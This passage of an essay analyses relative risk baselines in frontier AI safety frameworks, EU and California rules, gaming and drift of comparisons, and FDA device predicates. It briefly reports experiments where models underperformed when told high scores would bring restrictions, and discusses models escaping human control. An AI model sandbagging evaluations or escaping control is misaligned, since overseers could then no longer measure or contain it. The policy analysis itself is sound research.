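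- To judge whether AI was speeding up AI research, it used the average pace of progress from early 2018 to early 2024.
- To judge its safeguards, it asked whether attackers could consistently get answers that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools".

Because the other available tools can change, unlike the online resources of 2023, a careless competitor could make Anthropic's safeguards test easier to pass without anyone invoking the footnote.

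### The rewrite of 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Four smaller revisions followed, ending with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. According to its introduction, the old policy committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. Anthropic now argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers, and that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

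The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic still promises that, whatever competitors do, its protections will be at least as strong as its existing ones, which include filters on dangerous requests and security against theft. For AI that can automate research, it promises particular projects, such as logging and analysing all critical AI development inside the company, but no particular level of safety. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

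Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it can or until it no longer has a significant lead |
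| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

This table omits the situation that motivated the rewrite, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case, but it remains free to do so, as it clarified in version 3.1.

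### What Anthropic must disclose

Anthropic replaced the unconditional promise with duties to explain itself. It now publishes a *risk report* every three to six months, which must estimate the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards. It has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk other developers' models already pose. In the invented example of a yearly disaster risk that rises from 1.8% to 2.0%, a company with this duty could not report the 0.2-point increase without the 2.0% total.

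Further duties apply if Anthropic finds that the absolute risk from AI across the industry is high and defends going ahead partly on marginal grounds. It must then describe

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors;
- how far the comparison influenced its assessment;
- what benefits come from keeping its models available or developing stronger ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

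Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve a risk report. If a marginal argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body set up to oversee the company, must also approve it. Version 2.2 required the board to approve any change to the policy, but the board only had to consult the trust. The approval rule is therefore stricter now, although the underlying commitment is weaker.

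Anthropic has to judge for itself whether these rules apply. It must do the extra analysis if a marginal argument plays some part in a decision, but it needs the extra approvals only if the argument plays a major part. The policy does not define the difference. If Anthropic concludes that the industry-wide risk is not high, it does not have to provide the comparison with competitors or the account of its lobbying.

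Anthropic defines a marginal argument as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower in view of the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems. A competitor's model counts as unavoidable only if Anthropic could not have prevented it or made it less dangerous. This condition is important because a company at the front of the field can influence what others build.

### Was the old promise ever unconditional?

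GovAI's overall assessment of version 3.0 is mixed. Readers now get an estimate of absolute risk and a record of how the company justified proceeding, but the company no longer promises to stop regardless of what others do.

Writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) expects some people to be upset that Anthropic has moved away from "binding ourselves to the mast". He disputes how much has been lost, because the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

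The footnote in version 2.2 supports him on the facts. But it let Anthropic lower its requirements only after a competitor had created a serious risk or was about to. By Anthropic's own account, that situation had not arisen when the 2026 rewrite removed the general commitment, so anyone who relied on the old policy lost a protection that the footnote would still have left in place.

### A changed date and a changed rate

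Version 3.4 still uses 2023 as a baseline, but the comparison has changed. One threshold concerns new chemical and biological weapons that could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model for work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. According to a footnote, "otherwise" could mean a world with access only to "the best AI models as of 2023".

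So the team in the comparison has a chatbot as good as GPT-4, which settles a question that "2023-level online resources" had left open. This is no longer strictly a pre-AI baseline, but later releases still cannot change it. The threshold for known weapons has lost its date. Version 3.4 asks only whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and an evaluator has to look elsewhere for the baseline. (The system card for Claude Mythos Preview names the tools of 2023.)

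Anthropic considers its threshold for automating AI research crossed if AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. A footnote gives an example in which progress normally multiplies *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, by 9 in a year. Doubling the rate would then mean multiplying it by 81 in a year, which would normally take two years.

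Suppose that progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 9, the same as before. Researchers now achieve in one year what would have taken them two without AI ($3 \times 3 = 9$), so AI has doubled the pace. Under Anthropic's July revision, this case does not cross the threshold, because progress has to be twice as fast as both the expected pace without AI's help and the fastest sustained pace in the past.

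These are Kamm's two comparisons again. Anthropic requires both because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady pace gives less reason to expect it. The drawback is that AI could account for half the pace of progress without crossing this part of the threshold.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, tested the new rules. Its case about *misalignment*, where a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, rests mainly on three claims about Anthropic's own models: they are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, the expected harm from their known misalignment is low, and the company would probably limit the damage from several other kinds of misalignment. None of these claims compares Anthropic's models with a competitor's.

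The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the whole report. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment, automated research and biological weapons as low. The report discusses marginal risk, but its main argument is that the absolute risk is low and the benefits of Anthropic's continued AI development outweigh it. The low ratings do not determine whether the extra duties apply, because those depend on the risk from the whole industry.

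Anthropic puts numbers on one of the ratings, the risk of a catastrophe from a newly designed weapon, by multiplying three ranges. It gives each threat actor a 1% to 10% chance of making a serious attempt and a 1% to 10% chance of succeeding. If an actor succeeds, the chance that someone uses the weapon, deliberately or accidentally, is 5% to 20% per decade. The result for a single actor is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade. Mowshowitz quotes a total of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what ten such actors would give.

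The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. Mowshowitz thinks several inputs are too low, and that even 2% per decade would make this a very important risk to contain. He also notes that "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definitions. Anthropic has estimated an absolute risk but has not compared it with an absolute limit, so the reader has to decide whether 2% per decade is acceptable.

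The report is also relevant to the word "unavoidably". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges several ways its work speeds up other developers. Some train their models on Claude's answers without permission, others use Claude to do AI research, and Anthropic's success encourages investment. If a competitor's model is dangerous partly because its developer copied an earlier Claude, subtracting that model's risk as part of the baseline also subtracts some of the harm Anthropic helped cause.

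Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. On his view, few of the risks from other developers are strictly unavoidable, although many may be beyond one company's control.

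In November, Anthropic acted more cautiously than the three situations in its policy might suggest. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report, states that the company had activated part of its policy. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) then reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Either an absolute or a marginal standard could justify the pause. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic probably has the most capable models in the world, and if so, releasing a stronger one could add substantial risk even compared with the best models already available.

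### Five other developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 uses an earlier baseline than Anthropic does. A model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so this is a pre-AI baseline. Anthropic's newer baseline would leave out some of the help that OpenAI would count as uplift, because the best models of 2023 could already provide it.

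OpenAI also has an exception for careless competitors. If another developer releases or develops a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it may make the adjustment only if

- it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
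- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI's rule is more precise than Anthropic's 2025 footnote, which set no minimum for the lowered safeguards and applied even if a competitor was only on track to cross a threshold. But OpenAI's minimum is relative to the competitor's safeguards. If the competitor has none, almost any safeguards are more protective, and the limit depends mostly on the first condition, which is OpenAI's own judgement about marginal risk.

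Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 included a broader condition. The company recommended some protections for the whole industry because they help society much less if only one company adopts them. Its own adoption of the framework's protocols might therefore depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic took much the same position a year later but added duties to disclose and approve. In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind set the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at uplift that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". This threshold combines a comparison with a minimum size of harm, but its definition doesn't include a year for the comparison.

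Under Meta's test of February 2025, whether a model falls into the highest risk category depends partly on competitors' models. Meta would stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk enough for the planned release. If two companies develop models that each enable the same attack, neither model is the unique means of carrying it out, so each company can excuse itself by pointing to the other, as the two gunmen do. Meta's second category is less exposed to this problem because it covers models that give significant help towards a scenario without fully enabling it. Meta would not release such a model until it had reduced the risk.

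Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from the same month, is the most explicit about using a post-AI baseline. Its assessors consider what a model adds to currently available tools and information, including open-weight models. Amazon's phrase "existing tools" could include or exclude such models. However, Gupta and colleagues gave the control group in their Amazon trial a search engine rather than a rival chatbot, which suggests that the phrase excludes them.

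| Developer and date | What a model is compared with | How a competitor's release can affect the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The best AI models of 2023, for new weapons | It can support a marginal argument, which the board and trust must approve if it plays a major role |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The tools of 2021, for known biological and chemical threats | OpenAI may lower its safeguards on the conditions above |
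| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Expected harm without the model's help, with no year given | Google DeepMind may not adopt protections that others lack |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether the threat could occur without this particular model | A threat that another model already enables is no longer unique |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | A stronger open-weight model raises the baseline automatically |
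| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools | It raises the baseline if "existing tools" includes AI models |

Companies therefore account for a competitor's release in two ways. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly use exceptions, which someone has to decide to apply and explain. Microsoft and Meta build the release into the assessment, so a model can fall below a threshold without any public announcement that the standard has changed. Exceptions are easier for outsiders to criticise because they know when the company has used one.

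Any of these companies can also rewrite its policy. Mowshowitz expects that a developer whose model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless will change the threshold or find another way around it. GovAI notes that California, New York and the European Union have used company frameworks as a foundation for regulation, which a company cannot rewrite on its own.

### The European Union's reference models

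The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. A model is in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The threshold therefore rises as the most advanced models improve, and a model that is among the best this year may fall outside the definition in three years, even if its abilities and the harm it could do are the same.

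The Act supplements this relative definition with an absolute threshold that regulators can check. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The threshold stays the same until the European Commission amends it, and a developer whose model exceeds it can still argue that the model does not pose systemic risks.

Developers can show that they meet their duties by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, while Meta declined. The Code's safety and security chapter requires developers to fully assess each systemic risk and then decide whether it is acceptable. Appendix 2 allows a shorter process for a model that is no more dangerous than one that has already passed.

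The older model must first qualify as a *safe reference model* for the risk in question, such as help with cyberattacks. It has to meet these conditions:

- It was on the market before the Commission published the chapter, or it has completed the full assessment, its developer found the risk acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models.
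- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risk is unacceptable.

A new model then counts as *similarly safe or safer* if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm and knows of no difference in design or safeguards that would increase the risk. It also must not score higher than the reference model on any relevant capability benchmark, apart from negligible error and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The developer must leave a safety margin for uncertainty about either model.

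A new model must meet the EU's test on every benchmark. Unlike the French rule for driverless transport, the test does not let a developer trade one result against another. Suppose the reference model scores 60, 45 and 70 on three benchmarks. A new model that scores 58, 44 and 66 can qualify. If it scores 30, 55 and 40, its average is much lower, but it cannot qualify unless the ten-point gain on the second benchmark is immaterial.

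If a model is similarly safe for a particular risk, the developer has fewer duties for that risk. The developer does not need independent outside evaluators to test the model before release, and does not have to give outside researchers the special access that would help them monitor it afterwards. Developers normally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, but they can skip this for a model that is similarly safe for all of its identified risks.

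The arrangement avoids some of the weaknesses of a plain comparison with the last model. The reference model normally has to pass an absolute test first, so the developer relies on a judgement that its risk was acceptable as well as a measurement of how much changed. A model that took the shorter route has not completed the full assessment, so it apparently cannot serve as the reference for the next one. That would stop a developer from building a long chain of models, each slightly riskier than the last. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

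The exception for older models is weaker. A model on the market before July 2025 can be a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as nobody has good reason to think it unsafe. Like European railway law, the rule treats what is already in use as acceptable, but AI models don't have the railways' long record.

The Code uses a different comparison for security. A developer is exempt from the Code's commitment to protect a model from theft if the model is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one they could download. No one has to show that the downloadable model is safe, so a single careless release can remove the security duty for every weaker model.

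### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, came into force in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk with fixed numbers. The risk must be that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

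- expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, carried out by the model without meaningful human oversight;
- the model escaping the control of its developer or user.

These figures do not change when a competitor releases something worse. But they limit only the size of the harm, and the statute sets no maximum probability. The risk has to be "foreseeable and material", so a developer must decide whether a one-in-a-million chance of 60 deaths counts. The phrase "materially contribute" resembles the test British courts adopted for asbestos cases, since a developer can contribute to a disaster that might have happened without its model.

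For information, the law contains an exclusion that amounts to a pre-AI baseline. A risk does not count if it comes from information that a model produces and that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A *foundation model* is, roughly, a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data. A developer can therefore cite textbooks, journals and ordinary websites as the other source, but not a competitor's chatbot or an open-weight model that anyone can download.

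SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used a slightly different comparison from SB 53. It excluded information that an ordinary person could get from sources other than a "covered" model, meaning one above certain thresholds for computing power and cost. A smaller AI model could therefore have counted as an alternative source, which SB 53 does not allow.

Suppose a model gives a user a dangerous laboratory protocol. The exclusion applies if a journal has printed nearly the same protocol, but not if the only other source is a model that a foreign company has released for download. Many cases are less clear. A model might combine facts from forty papers into one set of instructions, or work out why a user's experiment failed. Each fact may be public, but the finished advice may not be available anywhere in a similar form. The trials with novices suggest that much of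 the help from AI is of this kind, so the meaning of "substantially similar" could decide many of the cases that matter most. The statute also does not spell out whether the source is the website or the model when a website republishes a chatbot's answer.

SB 53 requires large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and to follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not forbid developers from releasing a model that poses such a risk. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could cover a misleading claim that its model adds almost no risk.

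Anthropic's voluntary policy defines "catastrophic risk" more loosely than SB 53 does, and the company deals with the statute in separate documents. An argument about marginal risk that satisfies its board and trust might therefore still leave a risk that counts under the statute. The statute's exclusion would not help if the danger came from a model's actions rather than from information it gave someone. A cyberattack a model carries out on its own counts even if criminals already have another model that could do the same.

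## How can a relative standard be gamed, and how does it drift?

However a relative standard is worded, the company that wants to release the model often carries out the comparison itself. It can game the standard by deliberately skewing the comparison. Accepted risk can also rise through *baseline drift*, even when everyone measures honestly and follows the rules, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. An auditor can catch gaming by checking the measurements, but this won't catch drift, which doesn't require any false measurements.

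### Five ways to game a comparison

A developer can shrink its model's measured marginal risk by raising the baseline, lowering the new model's score, or spreading the difference over several releases. Suppose a company may release a model only if it raises novices' success at a dangerous task by no more than 5 percentage points. In a fair comparison, 24% succeed with the best model they can already get and 32% succeed with the new one. That 8-point increase is 3 points over the limit, so the new model fails. The table shows how the company could make it pass. The percentages are made up.

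| Method | Reported difference | Documented or only possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a riskier reference model, with which 34% succeed | −2 points | Documented for medical devices, without proof of intent; only possible for AI |
| Overstate a competitor's abilities or understate its safeguards, so that 28% seem to succeed with its model | +4 points | Only possible |
| Test the new model weakly, so that 27% succeed with it | +3 points | Only possible as a developer's tactic; documented in experiments where the model itself underperformed |
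| Give the control group unusually good tools, so that 29% of it succeeds | +3 points | Documented as an accident; only possible as a tactic |
| Release the model in two steps, at 28% and then 32% | +4 points each time | Only possible as a tactic; documented for medical devices as gradual change |

If a developer can choose the reference model, the standard is easiest to meet when it picks the most dangerous model the wording allows. Comparing a new model with the company's own previous one has a related flaw, because a company that was careless with its last model is allowed more risk with the next.

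A company can exaggerate what a rival's model can do with little risk, because outsiders can't easily check. The rival's own advertising may even support the claim.

Capability tests are easy to weaken because a poorly run test and a weak model can produce the same low score. A developer could give testers too little time, leave the model's refusals switched on, or recruit the wrong users. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that companies' thresholds often don't specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. A company that tests only novices may miss the help an expert would get. A model can also score below its ability without the developer's knowledge, in which case the developer would report a low marginal risk in good faith. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual when researchers told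 them that high scores would trigger restrictions on their use.

In the computer-based trial of biology novices, giving the control group good tools accidentally erased the advantage on the exercise for which both groups had the source paper. A developer could do the same deliberately to hide uplift.

Splitting a release gets around the standard only if the baseline moves. In the table, the second step adds 4 points because the company compares it with the first step. Compared with the original 24%, the total increase is 8 points, and the release fails.

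### How small increases add up

Now suppose nobody cheats. Each new model may add up to 10% to the risk of the one before it, and every developer uses the whole allowance. If the original risk is $R_0$, the risk after $n$ releases is

$$R_n = R_0 \times 1.1^n$$

| Number of releases | If each adds 10% of the latest risk | If each adds 10% of the original risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 times the original | 1.10 times |
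| 5 | 1.61 times | 1.50 times |
| 10 | 2.59 times | 2.00 times |
| 20 | 6.73 times | 3.00 times |

If the yearly chance of a disaster started at 1.0% and each release raised it by 10% of its previous value, it would reach about 2.6% after ten releases. It would pass a ceiling of 1.5% at the fifth release, although that release would look no worse relative to its predecessor than the four before it.

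An allowance stated as a percentage grows along with the risk. Here the first release adds 0.10 percentage points and the tenth adds 0.24. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. With an absolute allowance, shown in the last column of the table, the risk rises more slowly but still has no upper limit.

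The pace of drift also depends on how many companies share the baseline. One company with two releases a year would take five years to reach ten releases, while five such companies, each comparing its model with the newest one on the market, would take one year. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that the growing number of models released each year could easily lead to exponential growth in risk if developers use existing models as the baseline.

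Small steps are also hard to measure. Suppose 20% of novices succeed with one model and 22% with the next. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 8,700 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But after ten such relative increases of 10%, the success rate would be about 52%, and a trial comparing that model with the original would need fewer than 50 people in each group. Occasional comparisons with a fixed starting point would therefore reveal increases that release-by-release comparisons miss.

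Nobody has shown that AI risk grows by 10%, or at any other steady rate, with each release. A new model can be safer than the last if its safeguards have improved more than its dangerous abilities. The arithmetic shows only that a rule limiting the increase in risk from one release to the next permits steady growth and gives no signal when it happens.

### When the baseline is a competitor

Williams and colleagues, in their October 2025 brief for GovAI, examine one kind of baseline in detail. At least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks at that time considered risk relative to competitors' models, in some cases with a clause that let them lower their safeguards if a similar model had weaker ones. (Anthropic has since replaced the clause that the brief quotes.) The reasoning is that an attacker will simply use the weaker model, so strict safeguards elsewhere cost money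 and protect nobody. To rely on it, a company has to make three judgements:

1. The competitor's model has crossed a dangerous level of capability.
2. Its safeguards are weaker than the company's own.
3. Lowering the company's safeguards to match would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

Assessing a model's risk is difficult even for the company that built it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model definitely needed them. For a competitor's model, a company may have only published scores, which can overstate performance or come from tests that aren't comparable. Companies can get better evidence by evaluating each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

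The second judgement requires a company to compare safeguards that may work quite differently. One developer might filter the training data and another might train its model to refuse, with equally good results. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous methods for judging even their own safeguards. People may also overrate their own company's precautions and underrate a rival's, and this mistake has the same effect when it is honest as when a company games the comparison.

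The third judgement depends on the type of harm. For misuse, the total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely to hold.

Suppose 100 people want help with an attack. Ten know that an obscure model will provide it, while the other 90 try only a famous chatbot, which refuses. If the developer removes the chatbot's safeguards because the same help is available elsewhere, the number of people who get help rises from 10 to 100. Even the ten who know about the obscure model may lack the computing power or skill to run it.

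The answer is clearer for accidents, because their number grows with the number of people exposed. Imagine that serious accidents, such as dangerous medical advice or encouragement of suicide, affect one user in a million each year with weak safeguards and one in ten million with strong ones. A careless company with 100 million users causes 100 accidents a year, and a careful company of the same size causes 10. If the careful company copies the careless one, the total rises from 110 to 200, and the 90 additional accidents all affect the careful company's users.

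Loss of control, like accidents, becomes more likely with each additional model. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, and those chances are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%. Williams and colleagues also suggest that escaped models might exchange code or strategies and become harder to contain, though this is speculation.

Safety standards could erode even if every judgement were perfect. One careless company could prompt all the others to lower their safeguards at once, or many small reductions could add up unnoticed. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline manufacturer persuading a regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. A competitor clause can make the least careful company the reference, but the French rule for driverless transport would not allow this.

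A company that uses such a clause could also face lawsuits. It could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable if it had recognised the risk, introduced a safeguard and later weakened it.

The brief gives reasons for concern but no example of a company that has lowered its safeguards on these grounds. Williams and colleagues still consider comparison with a baseline sensible in general, but they object to treating comparison with competitors as good practice before anyone has analysed it properly.

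### Three developers and a missing 80 points

Krueger, an AI professor whose organisation Evitable campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, attacks the idea of marginal risk in a post for his newsletter. He imagines a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that this would not become acceptable if another laboratory were equally careless. He thinks "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but not for putting everyone's lives at risk.

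The laboratory example is a weaker objection to marginal risk than it first appears. Two such laboratories have a combined monthly risk of 1.99%, so the second adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as it would if it were the only one. A regulator who calculated marginal risk correctly would not excuse the second laboratory. The regulator could excuse it only under a looser rule that permits any laboratory no worse than its neighbour.

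Krueger's other objections are harder to answer. Letting each company discount what the others do is uncooperative, because they can all follow that policy and still produce a danger that nobody would accept. A company can also make the marginal risk of each step as small as it likes by taking smaller steps at the same overall speed. A limit on the rate of increase would prevent this, but Krueger has not seen anyone propose one, and all the companies would have to share a single limit. Otherwise, if ten companies each add 1% to the risk every month, the total grows by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year.

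He also argued that the world has only three to ten leading AI developers, so one developer's marginal risk should be roughly a third to a tenth of the total. That would still be far too high if the total included a serious chance of human extinction. A commenter replied that the marginal share could be much smaller, and gave an example. Each of three developers independently has an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. Whichever system comes first decides the outcome, and it has a 90% chance of being misaligned. With $n$ developers, the risk of catastrophe is

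$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.2^n)$$

| Developers | Chance that at least one builds the system | Risk of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The developers are identical, so any of them can call itself the third. Each can truthfully say that the risk would fall by only 2.88 points if it stopped and the other two carried on. Added together, the three marginal shares come to 8.64 points, out of a total of 89.28. The other 80.64 points belong to nobody, although the whole risk would disappear if all three stopped. (This is the excuse of the two gunmen again, with probabilities.)

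Krueger accepted the correction and noted that his rough division works better when the risk is smaller. If each of the three developers had only a 1% chance of building the system, the total risk would be about 2.67%, and their marginal shares would add up to about 2.65 percentage points. The marginal shares account for almost all of a small risk but hardly any of a very large one, which is when a company would find its small share most useful as an excuse.

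The calculation also holds the other developers' behaviour fixed. The commenter agreed that it ignores the chance of coordination, and that with more developers, one of them is more likely to break an agreement. Krueger added that if one project alone carried such a risk, its developer would have good reason not to start. The problem would then be mainly coordination, since each developer would prefer to stop if it could trust the others to stop too.

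Another commenter objected that people at AI companies defend their work by arguing that their involvement improves the odds of a good future, not by calling its marginal risk small. Krueger replied that he was criticizing marginal risk as an accepted concept in policy, whatever particular people say about their jobs. The three-developer example supports him on that narrower point, since a regulator who approved each developer for adding only 2.88 points would approve all three.

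### Medical devices and "substantial equivalence"

The United States has used a relative standard for medical devices since 1976, so there is a long record of how such a standard works in practice. A manufacturer can sell most moderate-risk devices after persuading the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that each is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device, called the *predicate*. This process is known as 510(k), after a section of the law. Shapiro reports in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (2014) that about 98% of the devices that need review before sale go through it. In the 2013 financial year, the FDA issued 2,895 of these clearances and only 44 of the more demanding premarket approvals.

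The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and be at least as safe and effective. Differences in technology must not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness. As written, these rules prohibit the 10% increases in the drift calculation. A chain of devices can still drift if reviewers cannot detect a small loss of safety, or if what the devices do changes so much that "as safe" no longer has a clear meaning.

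Until 1990, a manufacturer had to be able to trace the chain back to a device from before the 1976 law. Congress then dropped this requirement, which removed the link to a fixed date. Shapiro welcomes the change because it freed the comparison from 1976 technology.

Researchers call the resulting problem *predicate creep*. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited a single predicate, but that predicate had predicates of its own, and the median mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. The study did not measure the ancestors' risks, but as an illustration, if each generation had been 10% riskier than the last, the risk would have nearly doubled over seven generations.

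In *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) traced the ancestry of the da Vinci Si surgical robot through 50 devices in 15 product categories. Its ancestors include forceps, freezing instruments and a positioning system that the FDA groups with operating tables. A manufacturer can make a large technological leap by combining features of several familiar devices. Lefkovich and Rothenberg also describe the DePuy ASR XL hip implant, which combined three features from different predicates, reached the market without a clinical trial and was recalled because it shed particles. Parts that are safe separately may not be safe together, and for the same reason Williams and colleagues suspect that attackers could gain something by combining AI models.

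### Chains of AI devices

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024) traced the lineage of 98 AI devices that help doctors interpret medical images. They found no mismatch in function along the chain for 73 of them, which flag urgent scans or mark possible abnormalities. The other 25, which help with diagnosis, all descend from two devices, one for breast lesions and one for bone fractures.

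The fracture detector, OsteoDetect, was the predicate for Transpara, which looks for breast lesions on mammograms. The makers of eight devices for breast lesions then claimed equivalence to Transpara, and one device for prostate cancer also descends from it. In another chain, the maker of a program that detects coronary artery disease on ultrasound claimed it was equivalent to a program that examines breast lesions on ultrasound.

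Youssef and colleagues accept that these clearances may satisfy the FDA's definition, which can group devices broadly. For example, the category for the original breast device covers any lesion that looks like cancer. But a good record at finding fractures is weak evidence of how often a program will miss a breast tumour. The chains therefore show that what the devices do has drifted, but not whether they became more or less safe.

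Later studies find the same pattern. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined all 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024. Of these, 94.6% used the 510(k) process. About a third of their main predicates did not use machine learning, and the median predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years. Manufacturers also have a practical reason to find a predicate, because the median review took 151 days under 510(k) and 372 days under De Novo, the process for new types of device with no predicate.

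*The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* compared products for intensive care with their predicates and found mostly small differences, such as a new algorithm or a different group of patients. Three devices had predicates meant for different conditions, parts of the body and types of scan. Large differences were a minority in both this study and the one by Youssef and colleagues.

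### Are the references themselves safe?

US rules allow a manufacturer to cite a predicate that has had a Class I recall, the category for problems likely to cause serious injury or death. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) studied devices with Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates the researchers could identify, 56 (44.1%) had a predicate with its own Class I recall. Devices that relied on such a predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a later Class I recall as devices with matched predicates (95% interval 3.6 to 11.4).

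This is the best evidence that problems in a reference can carry over to products compared against it. It doesn't prove that manufacturers chose bad references to get an easier comparison, since a firm improving its own faulty product would naturally cite the old version. Some types of device are also more dangerous than others, and matching may not remove all of that difference. Henry, an industry expert quoted by RAPS (2023), says a recall can also result from unforeseen circumstances or a change made after clearance, so the original comparison may have been sound.

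The problem looks smaller across the whole system. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) covers 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. Of these, 93.9% cited no predicate with an ongoing recall, and manufacturers had recalled 11.4% of the devices by the end of 2020. But devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled themselves. Recalls were also slightly less common among devices whose newest predicate was older. This fits the French demand for a reference system with a proven record, although the correlation cannot show that using older predicates reduced recalls.

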